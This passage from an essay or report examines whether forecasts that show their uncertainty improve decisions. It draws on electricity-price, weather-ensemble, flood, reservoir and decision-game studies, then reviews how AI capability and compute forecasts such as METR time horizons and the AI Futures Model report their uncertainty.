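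Some of the gain has nothing to do with uncertainty, because the control alone achieved 17% of the larger model's improvement and 40% of the smaller model's. But quantile regression clearly beat the control in both models. The average absolute error fell by a similar proportion to the RMSE, so a few days with extreme prices can't explain the result.

### Why intervals of constant width add almost nothing

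Historical simulation and conformal prediction also produce full distributions, yet they reduced the larger model's error by only 0.02. Their intervals have nearly the same width every day, and a little algebra explains why that makes them useless here. Suppose the 0.9 quantile is always the point forecast plus 3. A price model that contains both is

$$p=\alpha+\beta\hat x+\gamma(\hat x+3)=(\alpha+3\gamma)+(\beta+\gamma)\,\hat x$$

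This is the same straight line that the point forecast alone would give, with the coefficients split differently. The error quantiles do shift a little as the 364-day window moves, which probably explains the 0.02.

With this supply curve, uncertainty still raises the expected price. But if the uncertainty is the same every day, so is the increase at 30 gigawatts, and a sufficiently flexible model fitted to past prices will already include it. Adding a distribution improves such a model only if the distribution's spread or shape changes in ways that can't be predicted from the point forecast.

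This applies only to a downstream model fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. A planner who has no such record and works from an engineering cost curve has to include the uncertainty explicitly. Most AI planners are in this position, so a spread that never changes can still be useful to them. The spread in the four-year compute example was also fixed, and ignoring it made expected growth look far too low.

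The success of quantile regression must come mainly from re-estimating its constants and slopes every day, which lets the quantiles reflect how forecast errors have behaved over the past year. Uniejewski and Ziel instead attribute it to intervals that widen when the expected load or generation is higher. But on any given day, each quantile is a constant plus a slope times the point forecast, and so is the width of the interval. If the constants and slopes never changed, the algebra above would make these quantiles redundant too.

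A slope that drifts over time also lets the price model's response to residual load change. This could help in a period that includes the 2022 energy crisis, even if the drift has little to do with uncertainty. None of the 392 models isolates this effect, so the improvement over the control may overstate the value of the distribution.

### Extreme quantiles

LASSO kept the extreme quantiles of load and renewable generation much more often than the middle ones, especially for afternoon and evening hours. Uniejewski and Ziel conclude that rare situations, such as very little wind or a sudden surge in demand, affect prices disproportionately. Their conclusion fits a supply curve that is steepest when residual load is high.

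Other explanations are possible. A quantile near the middle of the distribution almost duplicates the point forecast, which is already in the model, so LASSO would tend to drop it anyway. The outermost quantiles also depend on a few days in the window, so they change most when those days enter or leave.

Using more quantiles also reduced the error further. The larger model's error fell from 24.17 to 23.61 with five quantiles of residual load from quantile regression, to 23.28 with 21, and to 22.75 with 201. Five quantiles achieved about two-fifths of the reduction achieved with 201. Kumar and Manning's forecast of AI models gives three quantiles.

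### Weather ensembles and electricity demand

Meteorologists often express uncertainty as an ensemble. They run a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and each run gives one possible future. *Using weather ensemble predictions in electricity demand forecasting* (2000), a memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is an early proposal to use ensembles to forecast electricity demand.

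Taylor and Buizza (2002) put each weather scenario through a neural network to forecast demand one to ten days ahead. The average of the resulting forecasts was more accurate than one based on the traditional weather forecast. The scenarios also gave an estimate of uncertainty that compared favourably with estimates based only on past errors. Unlike historical simulation, an ensemble can give a wider range when the weather is hard to predict and a narrower one when it is settled.

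Raw weather ensembles are known to be biased and too narrow. Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*, corrected this before using temperature, wind and cloud cover to forecast midday demand in Great Britain in 2017. They first calibrated each weather variable separately, which corrects the individual distributions but loses the information about which temperatures go with which wind speeds. They then reordered the calibrated values to match the rankings in the raw ensemble, so that a scenario that originally had the second-lowest temperature and the highest wind speed still does after calibration.

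For demand one day ahead, the model had an RMSE of 2,699 with no weather data and 2,204 with the raw ensemble. Calibrating each weather variable separately reduced the error only to 2,172, and restoring the links between the variables reduced it to 1,993. With the actual weather, which no forecaster could have known, the error was 1,806. At two, five and six days ahead, separate calibration produced slightly larger errors than the raw ensemble, so improving each distribution on its own can make the final forecast worse.

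Ludwig and colleagues did not test a point forecast of the weather as the input, so their results support keeping the links between drivers, not using an ensemble instead of a point forecast. The evidence that an ensemble beats a point forecast comes from Taylor and Buizza.

### Why several drivers need a joint distribution

The links matter to the British demand model partly because it multiplies weather variables together. One input, the cooling power of wind, is the square root of wind speed times the number of degrees by which the temperature is below 18.3 °C. The expected value of a product depends on how its two parts move together:

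$$\mathrm{E}[XY]=\mathrm{E}[X]\,\mathrm{E}[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Separate distributions supply the first term but not the covariance. If cold days tend to be windy, a model that draws temperature and wind independently will underestimate the average cooling power.

When drivers only add up, the mean of the total doesn't depend on these links, but the spread does. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much effective compute AI developers will have in four years, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In log10 units, let the standard deviation be 0.4 for compute, as in the earlier example, and 0.3 for efficiency, another invented figure. Both distributions are normal. The 0.9 quantile of effective compute could then be any of the following:

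| Relationship between the drivers | Standard deviation of the total | 0.9 quantile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in one always goes with slow growth in the other | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Fast growth in one always goes with fast growth in the other | 0.7 | 7.9 |

A planner who receives the two distributions separately can't tell which of these rows applies. Multiplying the two 0.9 quantiles gives the last row, which is correct only if the drivers always rise and fall together. The true relationship isn't obvious, because an investment boom could speed up both chip purchases and efficiency research, while a chip shortage could slow purchases and encourage the research.

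Uniejewski and Ziel avoided the problem by treating residual load as a single quantity with its own record of errors, instead of subtracting the quantiles of wind and solar from those of load. In the larger model, this gave an error of 22.75, compared with 23.10 when they entered the quantiles of load, wind and solar separately. In the smaller model, the separate quantiles gave a slightly lower error, 23.75 against 23.92. Combining load, wind and solar first is sensible, but it requires enough past forecasts of the combined quantity to estimate its errors.

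### Flood warnings in Glasgow

So far the outcome has been forecast accuracy. Researchers in water management have gone further and estimated what the decisions would cost.

In *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, Verkade and Werner (2011) studied the White Cart Water, a small river that floods homes in southern Glasgow. They reconstructed four forecasts a day over a period of nearly eleven years and simulated two warning systems. One issued a warning whenever the forecast water level exceeded the flood level. The other used the same rule as the road-salting company, comparing the probability of a flood with the cost of responding.

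With three hours' notice, the single-value system caught 6 of 15 flood events and raised 2 false alarms. Issuing a warning whenever the forecast probability of flooding reached 20% would have caught 13 and raised 7 false alarms. If responding costs a fifth of the loss it avoids, the single-value warnings are worth 37% as much as perfect warnings by Verkade and Werner's formula, and the probability-based warnings 75%. Expected flood damage without any warnings is about £395,000 a year. Perfect warnings would save about £8,500 a year under these conditions, so the single-value warnings would save roughly £3,100 and the probability-based warnings £6,300.

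The probability forecasts had lower costs than the single-value forecasts at every lead time, but the comparison favours the probability forecasts. Verkade and Werner chose the best probability threshold for each type of user in hindsight, using the same small set of floods on which they compared the forecasts. They also held the single-value system to one fixed rule, even though a user could decide to warn when the forecast was somewhat below flood level.

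That second restriction probably accounts for the whole gain. Verkade and Werner calculated the probabilities from the single-value forecasts, using a relationship they had fitted once to earlier data. Each forecast level therefore always had the same flood probability, and warning at 20% is equivalent to warning at some lower water level. They acknowledge that adjusting the single-value threshold "may bring identical benefits". To do this, the user needs a record of past errors and has to choose a threshold that fits the costs. A published probability saves the user that work, which helps people who have no access to the record.

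### Pumping water into a reservoir

*Assessing the value of seasonal hydrological forecasts for improving water resource management* (Peñuela, Hutton and Pianosi, 2020) provides a better example of a distribution changing a decision. It simulates two reservoirs in the south-west of the UK between 2005 and 2016. In winter, the operator can pump river water into one of them to prepare for the summer. Pumping is expensive, and the money is wasted if spring rain would have filled the reservoir anyway. Operators usually plan for a repeat of the worst drought on record, in 1975–76.

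Peñuela and colleagues replaced this worst case with an ensemble of 25 seasonal forecasts and searched for the pumping plan with the best average results. When the simulated operator prioritized water supply but still considered costs, this plan stored more water than the usual practice and cost less. They then repeated the exercise with only the mean of the 25 forecasts, which leaves out the risk of a dry winter. Pumping costs fell, but so did stored water, whichever goal the operator put first.

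The operator didn't need all 25 forecasts. Ten to twenty gave similar results, though with five the operator ended up with noticeably less water.

Two dry winters produced most of the benefit. The largest savings on pumping came in 2010–11 and the largest increase in stored water in 2011–12. The forecasts weren't at their most accurate in either winter. A study that stopped in 2010 could have reached a much less favourable conclusion. The improvement in storage was below 2% on average, although even that could matter in a severe drought.

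Accuracy was a poor guide to value here. After bias correction, the 25 forecasts were less accurate by the CRPS than a simple ensemble built from past years' weather. But when water supply was the priority, using the corrected forecasts improved both storage and cost compared with the usual practice, while using the simple ensemble increased storage only through higher spending on pumping.

### Thousands of test days against a few years

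The German price forecasters got 24 new outcomes every day. With one outcome a year, they would have needed 728 years to fill their 728-observation window. Kumar and Manning's record is too short to use for choosing among 201 quantiles or testing whether the extreme ones matter most. The 6% and 11% improvements in Germany therefore don't indicate how much an AI forecaster should expect to gain.

The distributions themselves also depended on fast feedback. Quantile regression estimated them from a year of recent errors, and each new day's results soon entered the calculation. A forecaster who predicts in 2026 how much compute developers will use in 2030 has very few completed four-year forecasts to learn from, and even those may be misleading because the industry has grown. The forecaster has to set the spread largely by judgement, and a planner may have committed the money before anyone can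 tell whether the spread was too narrow.

The arguments that don't depend on fitting distributions to data carry over better to AI. Jensen's inequality, for example, holds regardless of the number of observations. Links between drivers are probably more important for AI than for electricity, because a compute forecast multiplies investment, chip performance and efficiency over several years. But short records also make those links hard to estimate, so an AI forecaster would have to state an assumption about them and show how much the result depends on it.

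Even a reliable gain in accuracy might not improve decisions. Uniejewski and Ziel suggest that traders and grid operators could benefit from their method, but they measured errors in price forecasts and did not simulate any trades. Raeth and Ludwig simulated wind farm owners who must promise an amount of power in advance. At one day ahead, the owners had slightly lower costs when they used the machine-learning weather model instead of the conventional one, even though its CRPS for wind speed was slightly worse.

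The flood and reservoir studies do include costs, but their decision-makers are also simulated and follow the chosen rule every time. Verkade and Werner caution that the benefits depend on users applying the right rule, which real users may need training to do.

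## Experiments on people deciding with uncertain forecasts

Unlike the simulated decision-makers in the flood and reservoir studies, real people may misread a probability, ignore it or act at the wrong threshold, and only experiments can show how often they do. In most of these experiments, volunteers played a short game with a forecast, two actions to choose from and a known payoff for each outcome. They usually chose better when they knew how uncertain the forecast was, but the gains were often modest. In one experiment on inflation forecasts, the extra information did slight harm.

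### Salting roads

Roulston and colleagues turned the road-salting company into a game for 51 students at Pennsylvania State University. Each student played three months of 30 nights, starting each month with 30,000 tokens. For each night, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. The experimenters then picked one month at random and paid the student a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of it.

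One group of 17 students saw only a point forecast, though they knew the average error was about 2°F. A second group of 19 also saw the standard error for each night, so they could tell which forecasts were more reliable. Like the comparison of German price models, the experiment tested whether a spread that varies is more useful than a fixed one.

The second group's decisions had an expected profit of 15,590 tokens a month, 10% more than the first group's 14,180. The variance of profit, which measures risk, was 31% lower. Yet both groups earned the same average of 14,530 tokens, and in the second month the students with only a point forecast earned more. Everyone faced the same 90 nightly temperatures. Some good decisions turned out badly, and 90 nights were too few for better decisions to bring in more money. Expected profit is the fairer measure of a decision, because the experimenters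 knew the true chance of frost every night.

Most nights were easy to decide, since Roulston and colleagues found that an ideal player and one who simply salts whenever the forecast is within 2°F of freezing would choose differently on only 11 of the 90 nights. Six of those nights fell in the first month, when the standard error helped most. That may explain the larger benefit, but so may the students having the least practice then. Every group played the months in the same order, so it is hard to say which explanation matters more.

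### A flood gate and a wind farm

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) describes a similar game, played by 98 people in a session on flood forecasting at a scientific conference. Participants controlled a gate that could divert a river onto farmland to protect a town. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers, and a flood in the town cost 7,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should have opened the gate when the chance of a flood was above 2,000 / 7,000, or about 29%.

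They first played six rounds with the forecast water level, its error and the probability of a flood. They then played the same six forecasts in a different order, without knowing that they were the same. This time four of the forecasts came with no information about uncertainty, and the other two with only the error. The town flooded at 3.9 metres. For the four forecasts that lost all their uncertainty information, the shares of people who opened the gate were:

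| Forecast level (m) | Chance of flood | Opened with full information | Opened with level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 ± 0.07 | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 ± 0.16 | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 ± 0.37 | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 ± 0.51 | 24% | 44% | 10% |

When participants had full information, more of them opened the gate as the chance of a flood rose. When they had only the level, more of them opened it as the level rose, so they took the most precautions against the least likely floods. The gate should have stayed shut in all four cases, so most people wasted 2,000 tokens on each of the first two. On average, participants finished the second game with 3,000 fewer tokens than they had after the first, a tenth of their starting money. Of the 98 participants, 72 did worse in the second game, 14 did better and 12 did equally well.

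The design exaggerates the effect to some extent. Everyone played with full information first and then lost it without warning, which may be worse than never having had it. The second game also opened with a flood that most people failed to prevent, so they were probably nervous when the 3.81-metre forecast came immediately afterwards. Nerves can't explain the whole pattern, though, because one round later 90% of them left the gate shut for the 3.52-metre forecast. No real money was at stake.

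The third game came from a forecasting group within the wind programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA). Players sold the next day's output of an offshore wind farm, whose turbines shut down in very strong winds. Möhrlen and Fleischhut (2020), in *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative*, give the payoffs. Selling the full output earned 5,000 euros if the turbines kept running and lost 5,000 if they shut down. Selling half earned 2,500 or nothing. If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, selling the full output is better when

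$$5000(1-p)-5000p>2500(1-p)$$

which is true when *p* is below one third.

In each of 12 cases, players first decided using three point forecasts of power and one of wind speed. They then saw a range of possible values based on 75 forecasts and could change their decision. IEA Wind's *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experiments* (2020) gives results for 105 players, although other accounts of the game give the number as 120. Players changed 18% of their decisions, and 70% of the players earned at least as much as they would have with their first decisions. About 10% never changed a decision and so tied, which means that at most 60% came out ahead. The best score was 27,500 euros with the ranges and 25,000 without, and a single better decision could account for the difference.

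This game is the weakest evidence of the three. Möhrlen and Fleischhut called it "not yet a structured experiment". Players always saw the point forecasts first, so they were deciding whether to change a choice they had already made. People often stick to such choices, which would hide some of the benefit of the ranges. But a second look may improve a decision even without new information. The organisers designed a second game of 40 cases that presents the two kinds of forecast separately and in random order.

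### When a forecast is meant to coordinate people

A central bank publishes inflation forecasts partly to influence what people expect. If firms and workers expect prices to rise by 2%, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps make inflation 2%. The bank therefore wants people to adopt its forecast, whereas a road-salting company only wants to know whether it will freeze.

Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, tested whether a density forecast, which shows a range around the central projection, helps with this. They put 126 participants into groups of seven and asked them to predict inflation one and two periods ahead, over two runs of 30 periods. A formula then determined each group's actual inflation, mainly from the group's median predictions. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could also earn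 money by stating a margin of error for their predictions, with a higher reward for a smaller margin if it contained the outcome.

A third of the groups received no projection, a third received the bank's point projection, and a third received the same projection with a band of one standard deviation on each side. The computerised bank calculated its projection assuming that everyone would forecast rationally, so the projection was a good guide only if most of the group did. The table gives results for predictions one period ahead, with errors in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

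| Information from the bank | Average error | Error participants expected | Predictions within 5 points of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 27 | 15% |
| Point projection | 31 | 17 | 41% |
| Point projection and band | 34 | 30 | 34% |

(With no projection to follow, 15% of predictions were close to it by coincidence.)

Adding the band raised the average error by about 3 basis points and reduced use of the projection from 41% to 34%. Both differences were statistically significant only at the 10% level, so they could easily be due to chance. For predictions two periods ahead, use of the projection fell from 31% to 23%, a much clearer difference. Rholes and Petersen conclude that communicating uncertainty makes a point projection less effective.

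Participants who saw the band as well as the point projection were less sure of their own predictions, but had a much more realistic idea of their accuracy. They expected to be wrong by 30 points and were actually wrong by 34, while those who saw only the point projection expected to be wrong by 17 and were wrong by 31. The study also counts the lower confidence as a drawback, but it would be an advantage for a planner, who needs a realistic idea of their own accuracy to decide how much spare capacity to build. The payment rule rewarded small margins, so the stated errors are an imperfect measure of doubt, but the same rule applied to everyone.

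To separate the effects of coordination and information, Rholes and Petersen had another 119 people play alone, each in an economy that only their own predictions affected. With the band, 25% of these people's predictions matched the projection, compared with 38% without it, but the band had no significant effect on their errors. This fits the idea that the band harmed groups by making it harder for them to settle on one number. Difficulty coordinating can't fully explain the loss of trust, though, because use of the projection fell even more among people playing alone than in groups.

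The result is relevant to AI forecasts when the publisher wants many organisations to plan around the same assumption. A government might want electricity companies and data-centre developers to prepare for the same level of demand, and a single figure could then work better than a range. The result is less relevant to a regulator deciding how many examiners to hire, because that choice doesn't depend on what other people believe about the forecast.

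### Crying wolf

A forecaster can also recommend an action without giving probabilities. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared the two approaches with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest, and everyone knew that the loss would happen in about half of the rounds overall. Some students got no further information. Others saw the exact probability of a loss in each round, a recommendation based on that probability, or both. Students earned a dollar per 1,000 tokens and took home $17 on average.

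Without a forecast for the round, the best choice is to buy cheap protection and refuse expensive protection. This is the "usual action" in the table. The table shows how often students chose the better action, first for expensive protection and then for cheap protection.

| Forecast | When the usual action was better | When the other action was better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 70% | 22%, 28% |
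| Recommendation | 86%, 87% | 62%, 68% |
| Probability | 81%, 78% | 88%, 94% |
| Both | 83%, 83% | 82%, 91% |

Recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities when students only needed to carry on as usual, but probabilities worked far better when students had to do something different. A warning of unusually fast AI growth would normally require planners to do something different, since those who expected ordinary growth would not have prepared for it.

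Bolton and Katok attribute the difference mainly to the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after false alarms. They counted every earlier forecast that had pointed to the wrong action in hindsight. They estimated that ten such errors reduced the odds of a student departing from the usual action, when departing was right, by about 40% if the student could see probabilities and by about 60% if the student saw only a recommendation. A student who reads "80%" and then sees no loss has less reason to feel misled than one who was simply told to pay. The estimates hold the number of rounds constant; practice improved decisions and offset some of the effect of the errors.

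Anyone who guards against unlikely disasters will face false alarms. If the planner in the earlier example reinforces the electricity network against a 16% chance of 1,000-fold growth, the work will look like a waste in 84% of cases. If the forecaster had only said "reinforce the network", the planner might then ignore the next warning. Giving the probability should reduce this loss of trust, although the students who saw probabilities also became less responsive to forecasts after errors.

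A recommendation must also fit the user's costs. Bolton and Katok knew those costs, but a public forecaster of AI compute usually doesn't.

### Formats that helped and formats that misled

A simple measure of uncertainty can be enough. A third group in the road-salting game, with 15 students, saw the probability of frost as well as the point forecast and standard error. Their expected profit was 15,840 tokens, compared with 15,590 for students who saw only the forecast and standard error, and the difference was not statistically significant. The standard error is also useful to more people, because each user can work out the probability for their own threshold. This calculation is easy for a bell-shaped distribution of temperature but would be harder for the lopsided distributions common in compute forecasts, where the same margin on both sides would be misleading.

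Showing uncertainty bands on a chart helped in most of the wind-farm cases but failed in at least one. *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2020) describes a case in which players saw little uncertainty, concluded that the turbines would keep running, and wrongly sold the full output. When a forecast is near a threshold, the chance of crossing it can be substantial even if the band is narrow. Many players also asked for a best guess inside the bands.

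Explaining the method behind a recommendation was less effective than showing the probability. In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how the advice was based on comparing the cost of protection with the expected loss. This slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but didn't significantly increase how often students chose the better action.

Planners often face several forecasts that disagree, as they do with AI timelines. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, studied this in an online game about alpacas in Peru. Participants could send blankets for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 loss if the temperature fell below freezing, so they should have sent blankets whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. They first made 18 decisions from single forecasts, then 12 that each used a set of forecasts from different agencies,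 all supposedly reliable.

Each forecast was a curve of cumulative probability. Half of the 156 participants in the first experiment saw seven evenly spread curves, and the others saw only a shaded region between the highest and lowest curves. The researchers summarised each person's choices with a weight *γ* on the most favourable forecast:

$$p_{\text{used}}=\gamma\,p_{\text{low}}+(1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{high}}$$

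Here *p*_low and *p*_high are the lowest and highest forecast chances of frost. The average weight on *p*_low was 0.23 with the shaded region and 0.26 with separate curves. If the forecasts ranged from 10% to 50%, a typical participant would behave as though the chance were about 40%.

The display mattered more in a second experiment, in which 142 people saw nearly all the curves bunched at one end and a single curve at the other. Participants gave the lone forecast a weight of only 0.14 when it was the mildest. When it was the coldest, they gave it an average weight of 0.36, but about 39% of them gave it less than 0.2. A chart that shows one early AI timeline among many late ones may therefore lead some planners to dismiss the early one and others to plan around it. Shading the whole range would avoid this but would also hide how many forecasters hold the extreme view.

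Sarma, Hedayati and Kay can't say which of these participants decided well, because decision theorists disagree about how to combine conflicting forecasts. Decisions based on a single forecast do have a right answer, and people often missed it. In the first experiment, participants should have sent blankets once the chance of frost reached 20%, but the average participant waited until it reached 31%. Of the 83 people whose threshold was clear from their written answers, 61 used one that was too high and only 17 used 20%. One participant considered 40% conservative. The participants had passed a basic test of reading the curves, so most of their difficulty was in deciding how large a risk justified the expense.

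### From repeated games to a single decision

Ministers, regulators and company boards are unlikely to find a well-presented probability harder to understand than these students did. The experiments give little support for withholding uncertainty on the grounds that decision-makers can't cope with it. It is harder to infer from them whether a distribution would improve a large, unusual decision.

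In the road-salting and cry-wolf games, the probabilities were correct because a computer used them to draw the outcomes. Forecasts of AI in 2030 have no such guarantee. The experiments show that people can use good probabilities, but they don't show what happens when the published range is much too narrow. An official who trusts such a range may prepare less for extremes than one who gets a point forecast and adds a generous margin out of habit.

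The players also knew what each mistake would cost and had only two options. A minister deciding whether to fund AI safety research must judge how bad it would be to start too late or to spend too much, and can fund part of the programme or ask for another study. A better forecast of compute growth doesn't settle those questions. If people choose the wrong threshold even when they know both costs, they will probably find choosing one no easier when there is disagreement about how bad each mistake would be.

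Ministers have analysts, who could help them use a distribution better than a student working alone. An analyst can calculate the threshold and give the minister both a probability and a recommendation. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, this combination achieved most of the benefit of each. But staff and software can also remove information about uncertainty before the minister sees it. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022) report in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* that the software for managing electricity systems accepts only single values. Ramos and colleagues cite interviews from 2010 in which only 3 of 24 European flood-forecasting centres had a fully operational probabilistic system of their own, although all had access to probabilistic weather forecasts.

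Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. The road-salting students had roughly $15 at stake, and the flood forecasters had no money at stake. A board with billions at stake might calculate more carefully, or it might choose whatever would be easiest to defend if things went wrong.

A board that decides once also gets only one outcome to learn from. In the flood game, 74 people left the gate shut in the fifth round and the town flooded. In the sixth round, 70 of them opened it. The sixth forecast also had the highest chance of a flood, at 53%, so most of them had good reason to switch. But Ramos and colleagues found signs elsewhere in the game that a bad result influenced the next choice, even though it had no bearing on the next flood. Officials who judge a forecast by a single result may draw the wrong lesson, since even 90 nights of better decisions in the road-salting game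 earned nothing extra.

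## What AI forecasts report and how well they have held up

Many of the best-known AI forecasts don't give planners probabilities. Some are trend lines, and others began as full distributions but reached the public as a single year. The track record is short, but since 2025 AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. Several careful forecasters had put the chance of what happened at only a few per cent.

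### Trend lines and intervals on the slope

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute and estimates that compute for the largest models grows four to five times a year. METR fits the same kind of line to its time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, and adds an interval for the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, on its original tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. On a revised set of tasks, it doubled every 131 days, just inside that interval.

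The estimated doubling time greatly affects extrapolations of the trend. Over two years, the time horizon grows 21-fold if it doubles every 165 days, and 11-fold or 50-fold at the two ends of that estimate's interval. If it doubles every 131 days, it grows 48-fold.

Even the range from 11 to 50 is too narrow for a forecast of what a particular future model will do, because it covers only the uncertainty about the slope. Suppose an analyst has fitted a line to the logarithm of the time horizon of *n* models, released at dates *t_i* with an average of *t̄*. The typical distance of a model from the line is *σ*. For a new model released at date *t*₀, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

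$$s_{\text{pred}}=\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t_0-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, which will also affect the next model. The term 1/*n* accounts for uncertainty in the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty in its slope and grows as the forecast moves away from the data.

In one example, ten models are released six months apart and scatter around the trend by half a doubling. For a forecast two years after the last model, uncertainty about the slope alone gives a 90% interval that reaches a factor of 1.8 above and below the central forecast. Including all three terms raises the factor to 2.5. For a forecast six months ahead, the full interval is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale as the slope alone implies, because the scatter is the same however far ahead the forecast is.

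### When the trend bends

The formula assumes that the same straight line continues, but METR's trend has already steepened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A later post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, contrasts the old growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year with a recent rate of tenfold. Over two years, the old rate gives an 11-fold increase and the recent rate a 100-fold increase. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers have less room to shift spending towards reinforcement learning. Whether or not that prediction is right, an interval calculated from past data alone could not take such a judgement into account.

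There are also doubts about time horizons as a measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the doubling time was the same in both ranges, AI must have improved faster in the second.

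Errors in the human working times have a fairly small effect on forecasts based on the time horizon trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for them widened the intervals on individual time horizons by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would move the date of any milestone by only about five months.

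A more serious problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The best-known capability trend has become least precise at its most recent end, where a forecaster would start extrapolating.

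### One compute path, one capability path

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used compute as a driver for a forecast of the time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments. Both compute and the time horizon had grown at steady rates. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, the model reduces to

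$$\text{future horizon growth}=\frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}\times\text{future compute growth}$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's history since 2018 that if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. They then applied OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2029 if the past trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown would delay an 80% success rate on those tasks by seven years.

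Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of language models whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. They don't consider this result decisive, partly because the trend flattened somewhat at the top.

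The forecast still uses a single compute path and gives no probability that OpenAI's spending will follow it. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and offer a web tool that accepts other paths. Averaging over several paths would change the expected wait as well as add a margin of error, because the wait does not vary linearly with growth. Suppose that month-long tasks are eight doublings away and that the time horizon doubles every seven months at the current growth of compute. AI would reach those tasks in 4.7 years if that growth continues and in 9.3 years if it halves. If both are equally likely, the average wait is 7.0 years, whereas averaging the two growth rates first would give 6.2 years.

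However, a distribution of compute paths would not fix a mistake in the model's structure. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute rather than research labour limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent evidence from Anthropic contradicts the strongest versions of this view, because extra research labour from AI had roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute limiting it. Davidson also thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

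### Forecasts that do give distributions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, models the feedback loop in which automating AI research speeds up later progress. The group runs its simulation, the AI Futures Model, many times, drawing the uncertain parameters from distributions each time. This produces a distribution of dates for each milestone.

One influential parameter is the amount of effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group first set this parameter from METR's time horizons, even though nobody knows which horizon corresponds to such an AI. In August 2026 they added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate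 how fast uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend. For example, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The output is a real predictive distribution, but its width depends heavily on the group's beliefs about parameters like this one.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, connects investment in compute to automation and economic growth. Each run gives one path for one set of parameters. A user who wants a distribution must also decide how probable each set is.

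Expert surveys and forecasting platforms usually collect distributions but are known for their medians. Researchers surveyed thousands of AI specialists in 2022 and 2023 and combined their answers into a curve of probability over time, with an 80% interval that runs from years to centuries. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, also combines its members' distributions into a wide one.

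The survey medians also depend on the question. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say part of the gap arises because automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but they also found that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A planner who sees only the 2047 median can't tell how much the framing affected it.

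The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives no median and says progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Its executive summary attaches no probabilities to these possibilities, so an office that needs them to weigh costs would have to supply its own.

### One year taken from a wide distribution

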